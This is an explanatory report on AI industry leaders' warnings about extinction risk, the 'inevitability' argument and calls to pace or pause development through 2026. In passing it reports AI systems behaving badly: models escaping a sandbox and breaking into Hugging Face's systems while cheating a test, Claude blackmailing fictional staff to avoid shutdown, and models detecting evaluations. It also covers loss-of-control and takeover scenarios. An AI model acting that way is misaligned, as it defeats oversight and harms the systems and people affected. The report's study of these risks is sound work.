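# Tech leaders' warnings about AI and the argument that development will go ahead anyway

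## The warnings, the reply that AI will be built anyway, and the questions between them

Since 2014, well-known figures in the technology industry have warned that artificial intelligence (AI) could escape human control or kill everyone. Some of them run frontier companies, which train the most capable AI models. Elon Musk likened developing AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, according to IT之家's *马斯克：值得承担致命AI风险，AI最有可能带来全民富足* (2026), a Chinese news report. He later co-founded OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then founded xAI, now part of his rocket company SpaceX. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, who runs its rival Anthropic, signed a 2023 statement that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed it, according to ABC11's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have all continued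 to train stronger models.

The usual defence is the inevitability argument: someone will build advanced AI whatever any one person, company or country does, so holding back is pointless or harmful. Musk put it bluntly in a July 2026 interview with Zanny Minton Beddoes, editor-in-chief of The Economist, transcribed as *Elon Musk on AI* (2026). "Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't," he said. Minton Beddoes reminded him that he had once put the chance of killer robots wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%, and asked whether he would board one of his own rockets at those odds. He answered, "Yes, but you can't do anything about it." Musk's point was that nobody can opt out of AI the way a passenger can stay off a rocket. How much his own decision to build adds to a danger he says he takes seriously depends on whether he is right.

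Amodei (2026) made a more guarded version of the argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", and argued that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. On that view, a careful company does more good by taking part than by staying out. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That promise is hard to reconcile with the idea that it is always pointless for one company to stop, unless Anthropic would be stopping only to avoid being responsible for the harm itself.

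Both men mix two defences, one about whether AI development can be stopped and one about whether it should be. Musk told Minton Beddoes that even if a stop button existed "we probably shouldn't press it", because he thinks abundance for all is the most likely outcome. Someone who believes that doesn't need the argument that AI will be built anyway. That argument matters for people who think the world would be safer if AI development slowed or stopped, but who keep developing it.

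### What people fear

Loss of control means that an AI system pursues goals nobody gave it and people cannot correct it or shut it down. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed a small case: two of its models had broken out of a sandbox, a test environment with no direct access to the internet, and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*, reported OpenAI's explanation that the models were trying to cheat on an internal test. The economic damage was minimal. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that a more capable swarm of AI agents with similar faults might take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. The incident is good evidence that models will attack targets nobody assigned to them, but much weaker evidence about how far a stronger model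 would get. ABC11 also reported that people had switched off some of the guardrails beforehand.

Misuse is when a person or a state deliberately uses AI to do harm, for instance to make and spread a disease. It can happen even if the AI does what it is told. Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers had used its AI in a cyberattack on about 30 companies and government agencies.

People judge a slowdown differently depending on which danger they have in mind. Extra time helps researchers who are trying to understand and control their own models. But someone who mainly fears what a hostile government would do with AI will ask who gets ahead in the meantime. Amodei has both fears, which partly explains why he wants AI development to slow but not stop.

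The fear that has gained most ground in 2026 is of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop more capable successors with little human direction. *RSI Is the New AGI* traces the idea back at least to 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion". Each model speeds up the research that leads to the next, so people have less and less time to test what they have made. AI already does part of this work. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's own model, Claude, writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase, and that the company's engineers ship roughly eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress, so these figures do not mean that research is eight times faster. Humans also still direct the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement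 as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and says "We are not there yet".

Many people expect that loop to end in superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every mental task. Extinction risk is the chance that AI causes the death of all humans. "Existential risk" also covers a future in which people survive but have permanently lost control. A person's p(doom), short for "probability of doom", is their estimate of how likely AI is to lead to extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

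Such numbers are hard to compare. A p(doom) of 15% may refer to the death of everyone or to any disaster of that order, and it may cover the next decade or all future time. Minton Beddoes, for example, first put Musk's figure to him without a time frame, then asked about "10 to 20% in 10 years". Musk neither disputed nor repeated the figure, saying only that the risk is "not zero". ABC11 reported that there is no consensus on how likely any of the catastrophe scenarios is, or how soon one might happen.

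### Pacing, pausing and stopping

People who want to slow or stop AI development ask for different things. Pacing means deliberately developing AI more slowly than possible, without stopping. A pause halts the training of more capable models for a set time or until conditions are met. A stop ends such training with no plan to resume. Senator Bernie Sanders has asked for something close to a stop. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) described his push to force a pause and to make the most advanced AI illegal.

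The heads of the frontier companies who called for a slowdown in September 2026 were asking for pacing. Altman said progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be". *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports this alongside the objections of Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, who want each company to set its own speed. Altman's standard is loose because nobody can observe how fast a company would otherwise have gone, so a company could pace itself in good faith and still move faster than it did the year before. Amodei concedes that progress "will still seem fast", so he wants outside evaluators inside each company, with access like an employee's, to check that it is taking the time it promised.

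Reports often blur these terms. Fortune wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause, but by November Amodei was calling a pause infeasible. The company may have changed its mind, or "pause" may have meant something milder in June. Either way, a headline saying that an AI company wants to "hit the brakes" doesn't show what the company has offered to do.

### Three claims inside the word "inevitable"

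The word "inevitable" causes more trouble still. In January 2026 Amodei described humanity as entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", in an essay covered in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). His own company has written that recursive self-improvement is "not inevitable". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a critique of Amodei's plan, went further: "Nothing about the AI future is inevitable." These statements may all be compatible, because the word can stand for at least three claims:

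- Someone will invent the technology some day.
- No single party's restraint alters when the technology arrives, or how.
- The parties cannot reach an agreement to hold back together.

Suppose that only two companies can build a certain system, one by 2028 and the other by 2031, and that one of them is certain to build it. If the faster company alone holds back, the system arrives three years later and with a different maker's safeguards. The two companies could also sign a contract under which neither builds the system until inspectors have passed its safety tests. So even though the system is certain to be built, it would be a mistake to tell either company that its choices make no difference.

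Much of the inevitability argument's appeal comes from treating the plausible claim about invention as if it established the other two, which need evidence of their own. Musk's account of his own career fits poorly with the claim about single parties. He told Minton Beddoes that he created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, that Anthropic then grew out of OpenAI, and that these steps accelerated AI, "which wasn't really my intention". He concluded that "all roads lead to acceleration of AI" and that one can be sad about it "or join the club". But if founding OpenAI brought advanced AI nearer, one person's restraint would have delayed it. Such restraint might matter less today, with more companies in the race, but that depends on how many rivals there are and how close behind they are, which people can check.

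In a passage that Berkowitz quoted, Amodei wrote that the democracies can slow down by about as much as American companies lead their Chinese rivals. If they slow down by more than that, he wrote, Chinese projects will pull ahead.

The argument usually ends by calling a careful company's withdrawal "pointless" or "harmful", but these two claims are also in tension. If withdrawing does harm because a careless company takes the careful one's place, then who builds AI affects how it turns out, and the careful company's conduct matters. People who call withdrawal harmful therefore can't also claim that single parties make no difference, and they should explain why their own company is the careful one.

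The claim about agreement concerns a collective-action problem, in which everyone would gain if all held back, but each party gains by not doing so. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier companies described their industry in roughly these terms. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July, and it has since reached 1,171 signatures, including Amodei's. The signatories wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

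Their statement is sometimes taken as a confession that nobody can stop, but it reads better as a request for help with stopping, or at least slowing, together. Pressure not to slow down means that a company would put itself at a disadvantage by slowing down, but it could accept that and still do the world some good. And people who ask for tools to make an agreement work presumably think that an agreement is possible.

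The chances of an agreement also depend on what it would cover. Amodei thinks a pause is out of reach, yet he proposes that democracies coordinate on the pace of AI and then seek terms with China. Even if governments could not agree to ban superintelligence, they might still agree to share reports of accidents.

### What the evidence can show

The warnings and the reply that AI will be built anyway raise three questions: how much a warning proves, whether the inevitability argument holds, and how the warnings have affected public opinion and policy.

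Warnings from people who profit from AI are hard to interpret, because observers can find a selfish motive for almost anything such people say. The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* observed that Musk's recent optimism "conveniently serves his own interests". David Sacks, a former Trump official, suspected that the September 2026 calls for a slowdown were a "bid for regulatory capture", an attempt to get rules written in the big companies' favour. Letters, essays and interviews cannot show what anyone privately believed, but they do record what people said and when, which can be compared with what their companies then did. September 2026 allows a closer test, because several rivals called for restraint within hours of one another and their later conduct can be checked. Umoh's *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* proposed judging that conduct by whether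 a company that warns of a danger eventually changes what it does because of it. Surveys of AI researchers reach people with less at stake than a chief executive, though their answers are also opinions about an event with no precedent.

Careful argument can show which premises are needed to conclude that AI development is inevitable, and whether the conclusion follows from them. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on what others choose, can show when rivals would hold back and when they would race, given assumptions about what each stands to win or lose. Neither can show whether the assumptions fit real companies and governments, but history can help. A single technology that capable parties chose not to build is enough to refute the idea that whatever can be built will be, but judging whether AI resembles that technology requires a close comparison.

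Experiments give the cleanest evidence of what the warnings do. Researchers show a warning to people chosen at random and compare their answers with those of people who did not see it. This usually measures the effect of one message, read once, soon after reading. Polls track public opinion over years, and also salience, which is how much an issue matters to people compared with other issues. They cannot easily separate the effect of a warning from that of a frightening incident in the same month, and in the summer of 2026 the two came close together. To study the effect on laws and summits, researchers have to trace individual decisions and ask whether officials were responding to the warnings or to something else, such as lobbying. The same company may both issue warnings and lobby. Amodei has written that Anthropic helped to pass SB 53, California's 2025 law on AI transparency, and that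 he now wants binding rules modelled on those for aircraft.

### Timeline

- 1951: The mathematician Alan Turing predicts that AI will eventually take control from humans.
- 2014: Musk likens developing AI to "summoning the demon".
- 2023: Signatories of one open letter ask for a pause, and those of another statement warn of extinction.
- 2025: California passes SB 53.
- 4 June 2026: Anthropic warns that AI could soon build its own successors, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).
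- 21 July 2026: OpenAI discloses that its models broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- 23 July 2026: The Economist publishes its interview with Musk.
- 28 July 2026: More than 1,100 frontier-company employees ask for tools to pace AI.
- 12 September 2026: Amodei, Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind back slower development.
- 29 September 2026: AI companies and President Trump sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments.
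- November 2026: Amodei proposes legislation that includes speed limits on recursive self-improvement.

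## What prominent figures said and did, 2014 to August 2026

Before artificial intelligence had a name, Turing predicted that machines would take control. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, warned in *Science* that people who build a machine they cannot easily interrupt had better be sure its purpose is the one they really want. I. J. Good opened his 1965 paper on the intelligence explosion by claiming that humanity's survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early, though he added that the machine would have to be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

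At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in October 2014, Musk compared AI to a demon and said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps international. That December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Both men then signed a much milder open letter, dated January 2015, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Its signatories asked for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" and on avoiding "pitfalls", but did not mention extinction or ask anyone to slow down. Musk gave the institute $10 million for such research.

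In a 2015 blog post that Gizmodo later quoted, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He and Musk were two of the people who had sounded most alarmed, but that December, within about a year of their warnings, they became co-chairs of OpenAI, a new laboratory that aimed to build human-level AI.

### The pause letter of March 2023

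OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable model, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among more than 1,100 early signatories, and the institute now counts 31,810.

The signatories wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover "all key actors". If the companies did not act quickly, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. During the pause, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, checked by outside auditors and strict enough to make any system that followed them "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Six months was a short time to reach that standard. In a footnote, the drafters cited international AI principles as precedent, but those principles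 require only that a system pose no "unreasonable safety risk", a much weaker standard.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" gave several reasons for a pause, including propaganda, the loss of fulfilling jobs and the "loss of control of our civilization". It never used the word "extinction". People with quite different worries could sign it, so the number of signatures does not show how many signatories feared the worst. The letter also cited OpenAI's statement that at some point the most advanced developers might need to limit how fast they increased the computing power used to create new models, and responded, "We agree. That point is now."

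The pause that the Future of Life Institute called for was narrower than its reputation suggests. The institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) says the pause would not stop other AI research or the use of systems already on the market.

When the news broke, Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had yet to comment. Neither they nor any other company paused. Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical nuance, and that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time. A six-month pause might therefore not have disrupted OpenAI's plans much. But his remark about those plans was informal, and the signatories had asked for a commitment that outsiders could check.

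Musk had incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the date on the letter. He announced the company in July and released its first chatbot, Grok, in November. He may have been hypocritical, but someone can consistently want everyone to stop and still build if nobody does. His signature is weak evidence either way, because a ban on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have barely restricted a company without any model and would have given it six months to catch up.

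### Hinton leaves Google, and company heads sign a sentence

Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, had not signed. He told The New York Times on 1 May 2023 that he had left Google after a decade so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He no longer thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years or more away. He said that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he consoled himself with the usual excuse that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't.

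Hinton applied the inevitability argument to his own past and called it an excuse. He was 75 and eminent, so he had less to lose by leaving Google than a mid-career researcher would have. Still, he gave up a position to issue a warning, which few others in this history did. He said Google had acted responsibly.

Four weeks later Hinton headed the signatories of a statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco. The statement was a single sentence of 22 words (AIwire, *AI Researchers Issue Warning*, 2023). It began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and listed that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers deliberately kept it short, and the preamble explained that people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to open up discussion (DW, *Top AI executives warn of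 'risk of extinction'*, 2023).

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed Altman, Amodei and Hassabis among the signatories, along with executives from Microsoft and Google, professors from Chinese universities and scientists who had worked on every version of GPT. It also noted that leaders from Meta had not signed.

It is much less clear what these people had agreed to. The sentence implies that AI might cause extinction, but it gives no probability or date. A "global priority" could mean a research budget or a treaty, and the sentence doesn't assign the work to anyone. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had not signed a letter in March that would have required them to stop training, but in May they signed this sentence, which required nothing specific of them. Their signatures are good evidence that they were willing to call extinction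 a serious risk in public, which was new, but no evidence that they were willing to slow down.

All three companies went on training stronger models. OpenAI also appeared to respond to the warnings. In July 2023 it promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team working on how to control superintelligence. Ilya Sutskever, who had signed the May statement, led the team with Jan Leike. Both men left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote publicly that safety at OpenAI had taken a back seat to "shiny products", and he moved to Anthropic.

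Altman's position on regulation also changed. In May 2023 he told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models. Two years later he told senators that requiring government approval before a company could release a model would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. He may have sincerely changed his mind, but the danger he had warned of in a signed statement remained, and his company's models had become far more capable.

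### A right to warn

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, signed an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. It listed dangers ranging from entrenched inequality to a loss of control that might end in human extinction. The signatories asked to be able to speak about such dangers, rather than for a pause in development.

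Their reasoning was that AI companies know much more than the public about the risks of their systems, have weak obligations to share it, and bind their staff with confidentiality agreements. Ordinary protections for whistleblowers cover illegal acts, whereas most of what worried the group was legal. They therefore asked companies to promise four things:

- not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks
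- to set up an anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body
- to support open criticism
- not to retaliate against people who went public after other channels had failed

The four signatories still working at OpenAI all withheld their names, which supports the group's point about fear of retaliation.

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the former OpenAI employees who gave their names, had refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement when he left. He expected this to cost him shares that made up most of his family's wealth, though OpenAI later said it would not enforce such terms. His willingness to lose money in order to speak is strong evidence that he was sincere, though he could still be wrong about the danger. The chief executives who signed in 2023 did not face such a loss.

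### A prohibition with two conditions

The next big statement came mainly from outside the companies. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in".

O'Brien (2025) reported that Prince Harry and his wife Meghan had joined computer scientists, evangelical leaders and the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a republication of the institute's announcement, also named Susan Rice, national security adviser to President Obama, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Hinton signed this time, and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio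 and Stuart Russell signed all three statements. Gizmodo pointed out that Altman, Amodei, Musk and Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, did not sign. The organisers had nonetheless published earlier remarks by them.

| | Pause letter, March 2023 | Extinction statement, May 2023 | Superintelligence statement, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers named | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control | Extinction | Lost livelihoods and freedoms, loss of control, possible extinction |
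| Demand | Stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Treat the risk as a global priority | Prohibit the development of superintelligence |
| When the restraint would end | After six months or more | No restraint requested | When scientists agree on safety and the public consents |
| Company heads | Musk signed; Altman, Amodei and Hassabis did not | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis signed | Altman, Amodei and Musk did not sign |
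| What companies did next | Kept training | Kept training | Kept training |

The 2025 demand is stronger than the one of March 2023 because it has no time limit and its conditions might never be met. It is also weaker, because it forbids something that did not yet exist, so a company could keep training more capable models for years and deny that any of them was the forbidden one. The organisers did not say how to tell whether a model was covered, and their definitions differ. The statement's preamble describes AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the announcement describes AI that outperforms them at "most".

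The signatories did not fully agree on what they were asking for. Russell said, "This is not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", and described it as a requirement for adequate safety measures. In the same announcement, Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said experts wanted to ban superintelligence. I think both readings fit the text, since a ban with a safety condition is also a safety requirement, but they would lead to different laws.

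The number of supporters is uncertain. The statement's site shows 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a parallel petition by the campaign group Ekō, while the institute's main site lists 134,015. Both figures are well above the pause letter's total, but no government imposed the prohibition.

### Amodei's essays of January and June 2026

Amodei published a warning of his own in January 2026, and at about 20,000 words it was almost a thousand times as long as the sentence he had signed in 2023. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, asked readers to imagine a "country of geniuses in a datacenter": millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought this might be one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer. He sorted the dangers into five kinds:

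- AI systems turn against people.
- Terrorists or lone killers use AI to cause mass destruction, most worryingly with biological weapons.
- A dictator or a company uses AI to seize power.
- AI causes mass unemployment and extreme concentration of wealth.
- Rapid progress has indirect effects that nobody foresees.

On the first danger, he rejected the argument that AI trained to achieve many different goals will inevitably learn to seek power, and so destroy humanity. He considered this a vague story about incentives rather than a proof. His more modest claim was that training produces strange behaviour nobody intended, that some of it will be persistent and destructive, and that such behaviour will do more damage in more capable systems. In one laboratory test, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees after learning that they were going to shut it down. Testing a model before release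 may not catch such faults, because models can recognise that they are being tested, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in some of Anthropic's own evaluations.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, thought the essay worth reading more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei proposed that Anthropic train Claude on a document of values, study the model's internal workings to find out why it behaves as it does, and publish the faults it finds. He also wanted governments to pass laws making companies disclose their safety practices, to limit exports of advanced chips to autocracies, and to spread the gains through progressive taxation.

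These measures seem small compared with the situation, which he wrote a security official might call the most serious threat in a century. He explained that heavy rules often backfire and provoke a backlash, and that stronger ones should wait for stronger evidence. He thought that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable", because other companies would build it nearly as fast and authoritarian countries would keep going. He saw room for a "slight moderation" at most, in which the democracies would use whatever lead the chip controls gave them to build more carefully.

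Within five months Amodei wanted more. In April Anthropic had revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades in widely used software. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he treated this as the evidence he had been waiting for, writing in June that "now the risks are clearly here."

Under Amodei's new proposal, independent testers would have to examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. If the results were bad enough, the government could block the model's release or reverse it. He wanted to limit that power to the four dangers, with safeguards against political favouritism. Axios, in *Anthropic CEO says government should block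 dangerous AI* (2026), judged that his ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington and predicted that opponents would call them marketing.

This was a change from disclosure to compulsion, and it would bind Anthropic too. But a power to block releases would do little to slow recursive self-improvement, because a company can use a model internally to build the next one without releasing it. The danger Amodei described as automated research would first arise in that internal use. The essay's proposals concern deployment rather than training, so they would probably slow the sale of AI more than its development. Amodei did allow that AI might soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that more aggressive measures might then be necessary.

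Anthropic had addressed development more directly six days earlier, in its report on AI systems that build their successors. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the company and one of the report's two authors, thought some models might be capable of recursive self-improvement within two years, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). In a sentence that led to headlines about a pause, Anthropic wrote that the world would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" work on the most advanced AI, as quoted in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Anthropic was asking for the ability to pause, which is different from deciding to pause.

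### A plan to wait until 2040

Kokotajlo had founded the AI Futures Project, a small non-profit research group. Its 2025 scenario *AI 2027* described superintelligence arriving within about three years, with dire results, and Vice President JD Vance read it. On 9 July 2026 the group published a sequel, *AI 2040*, in which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence by ten years. Without the delay, it would have arrived in 2030. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

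The delay depends on a "verified slowdown", a deal in which the United States and China each check that the other is complying. Axios' *First look* (2026) described a plan in which companies in several countries would keep building more capable AI, but slowly. They would disclose everything except the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that outsiders could check their work. Thomas Larsen, another of the six authors, wanted the final stretch of development to take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

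Semafor called the plan a temporary pause on frontier research, while Axios stressed slower development, which is closer to pacing. Kokotajlo knew that governments were unlikely to agree, but he told Axios that it is still good to recommend the right thing "even if you think that your audience is probably not going to listen".

I think that is a fair defence of writing such a plan, but it doesn't settle whether one could work. The group added detail that the earlier letters lacked. The 2023 signatories asked for a verifiable pause without saying how anyone would verify it, and the 2025 signatories named conditions without saying how to meet them. Readers can dispute each step of a detailed scenario, which is hard to do with a single sentence.

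### The companies' staff ask for brakes

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into other companies' systems. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). He later said companies might have to pace AI development to give society time to adapt.

A week later, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. The list had grown to 1,324 names by 2 August (Willison, 2026). The signatories included Sutskever, who by then had his own company, Safe Superintelligence, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

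Yet Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, stressed that the statement did not ask any company to slow down immediately. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told her that "they don't want a pause". They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party holding every company to the same rules. Some would have gone further, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who wrote in a personal comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that "we must coordinate to slow down the race" to survive.

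### Who speaks, how soon, and what they ask for

In 2014 the best-known people warning about AI, Musk and Hawking, were not AI researchers. By July 2026 the scientists in charge of building frontier models were giving warnings too. The change is clearest at Meta, whose leaders did not sign the extinction statement in 2023. In 2026 Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, wrote that society might not be ready for the speed of progress.

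Outsiders continued to issue warnings alongside insiders, but the two groups asked for different things. Outsiders asked for a pause in March 2023 and a prohibition in October 2025. People running or working for the companies asked for AI risk to be treated as a global priority, then for freedom to speak, and then for tools that would make a slowdown possible. Kokotajlo asked for less when he was trying to change how companies treated their staff than he did once he was running his own group. Insiders weren't necessarily less worried. They may have better understood what a slowdown would involve, or had more to lose from one.

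The dates given for advanced AI have mostly moved closer. Musk and Hawking gave none in their 2014 warnings. The organisers of the 2025 statement wrote that companies aimed to build superintelligence "in the coming decade", and a few months later Amodei thought powerful AI might be one or two years away. These are estimates of different things, so they don't form a clear trend. The AI Futures Project moved its date later, from 2027 for superintelligence in its first scenario to 2030 in its second, assuming no slowdown.

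Requests for a slowdown did not grow steadily. The 2015 letter contained none. The pause letter was built around one and drew 31,810 signatures, but no company paused in response. The extinction statement two months later left the request out. In the summer of 2026, company leaders said publicly for the first time that they might need to slow down. By the end of August none of them had committed to a slower pace, though Altman said that the July breach had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training, at least briefly.

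## September 2026: heads of AI companies call for a slowdown

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July. About a week later, Anthropic announced that its own models had also left a test environment and got into real computer systems, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Both companies paused some of their tests while they added safeguards. OpenAI also moved resources towards safety while it paused training of its most advanced models, Heath reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026).

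### A researcher resigns and a colleague backs him

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote on X that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". In his view, they cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. He added that some people developing AI believe it could threaten human life by the end of the decade.

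Fortune reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. That figure probably refers to views, and one person can account for several. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported over 110 million views for the resignation post.

Evan Hubinger then publicly backed Coxon. He leads Anthropic's team on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans," he wrote. He put the chance of human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

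Hubinger's estimate is more precise than most p(doom) figures because it specifies both the event and the period, but it is still one person's judgement about something that has never happened. His remark about the missing plan is better evidence because it concerns his own workplace and speciality. Axios reported that some people saw his post as fear marketing, only weeks before a stock listing that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. They may be right, but a company would not normally try to attract investors by saying it lacks a plan.

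The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had removed from its charter a pledge to stop developing its models if it failed to control their risks. Amodei later said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. This is a weak substitute, because a company can lack control of its current models and still believe that safe AI is possible.

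### Why this warning spread

*Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) notes that people more senior than Coxon had said much the same thing at least four times since 2023. Leike's post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026 warning that "the world is in peril", drew about 1 million in two days. Since Coxon's argument was not new, the audience, the timing or luck must explain why it drew so much attention.

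Lichtenberg's main explanation was public anger about data centres, the buildings that house the computers AI runs on. Several polling organisations found that opinion turned against data centres in February and March 2026, and by September large majorities opposed having one nearby. People who already resented the industry over their electricity bills may have been more willing to believe that it was reckless in other ways, and Hinton did not have such an audience when he left Google in 2023.

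He also considered a less flattering explanation, which the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call an "availability cascade". The more often people hear a claim, the more plausible they find it, so they repeat it and others hear it more often too. Something arbitrary can start the process, such as when a post appears or who shares it first. A cascade can amplify a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show whether he was right.

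Axios wrote that inside an AI company, a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. To outsiders, Axios said, it sounded more like Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

These explanations are compatible, and one viral post isn't enough to tell how much each contributed. Anger about data centres can't be the only explanation, because Sharma resigned just as opinion was turning and reached about a hundredth of Coxon's audience. By September, the July break-ins had also given people a real example of AI systems doing what nobody had asked them to do, and a senior colleague who still worked at Anthropic had publicly said Coxon was right.

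### Amodei's three steps

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned, but gave two other reasons for writing it. He said AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that every frontier company should act as if it had happened to them.

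OpenAI had also addressed the subject days before the essay appeared, when Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company would support international approaches to deciding when development should "slow or stop". Coxon may have prompted the companies to act sooner, but they were probably already considering the subject.

Amodei proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

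1. Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished models.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify that the other side complies.

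The evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Amodei suggested METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, and cited the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, is an obstacle to the second step. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Amodei wanted a waiver from the US government so that companies could coordinate.

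Anthropic committed only to the first step, which does not slow anything down by itself. In September it had not promised to take any particular amount of time, so the evaluators had no slower pace to check. The parts of the plan that would slow AI development depended on rivals and the US and Chinese governments. There is still a case for starting with evaluators, because a promise to go slowly means little if nobody can check it.

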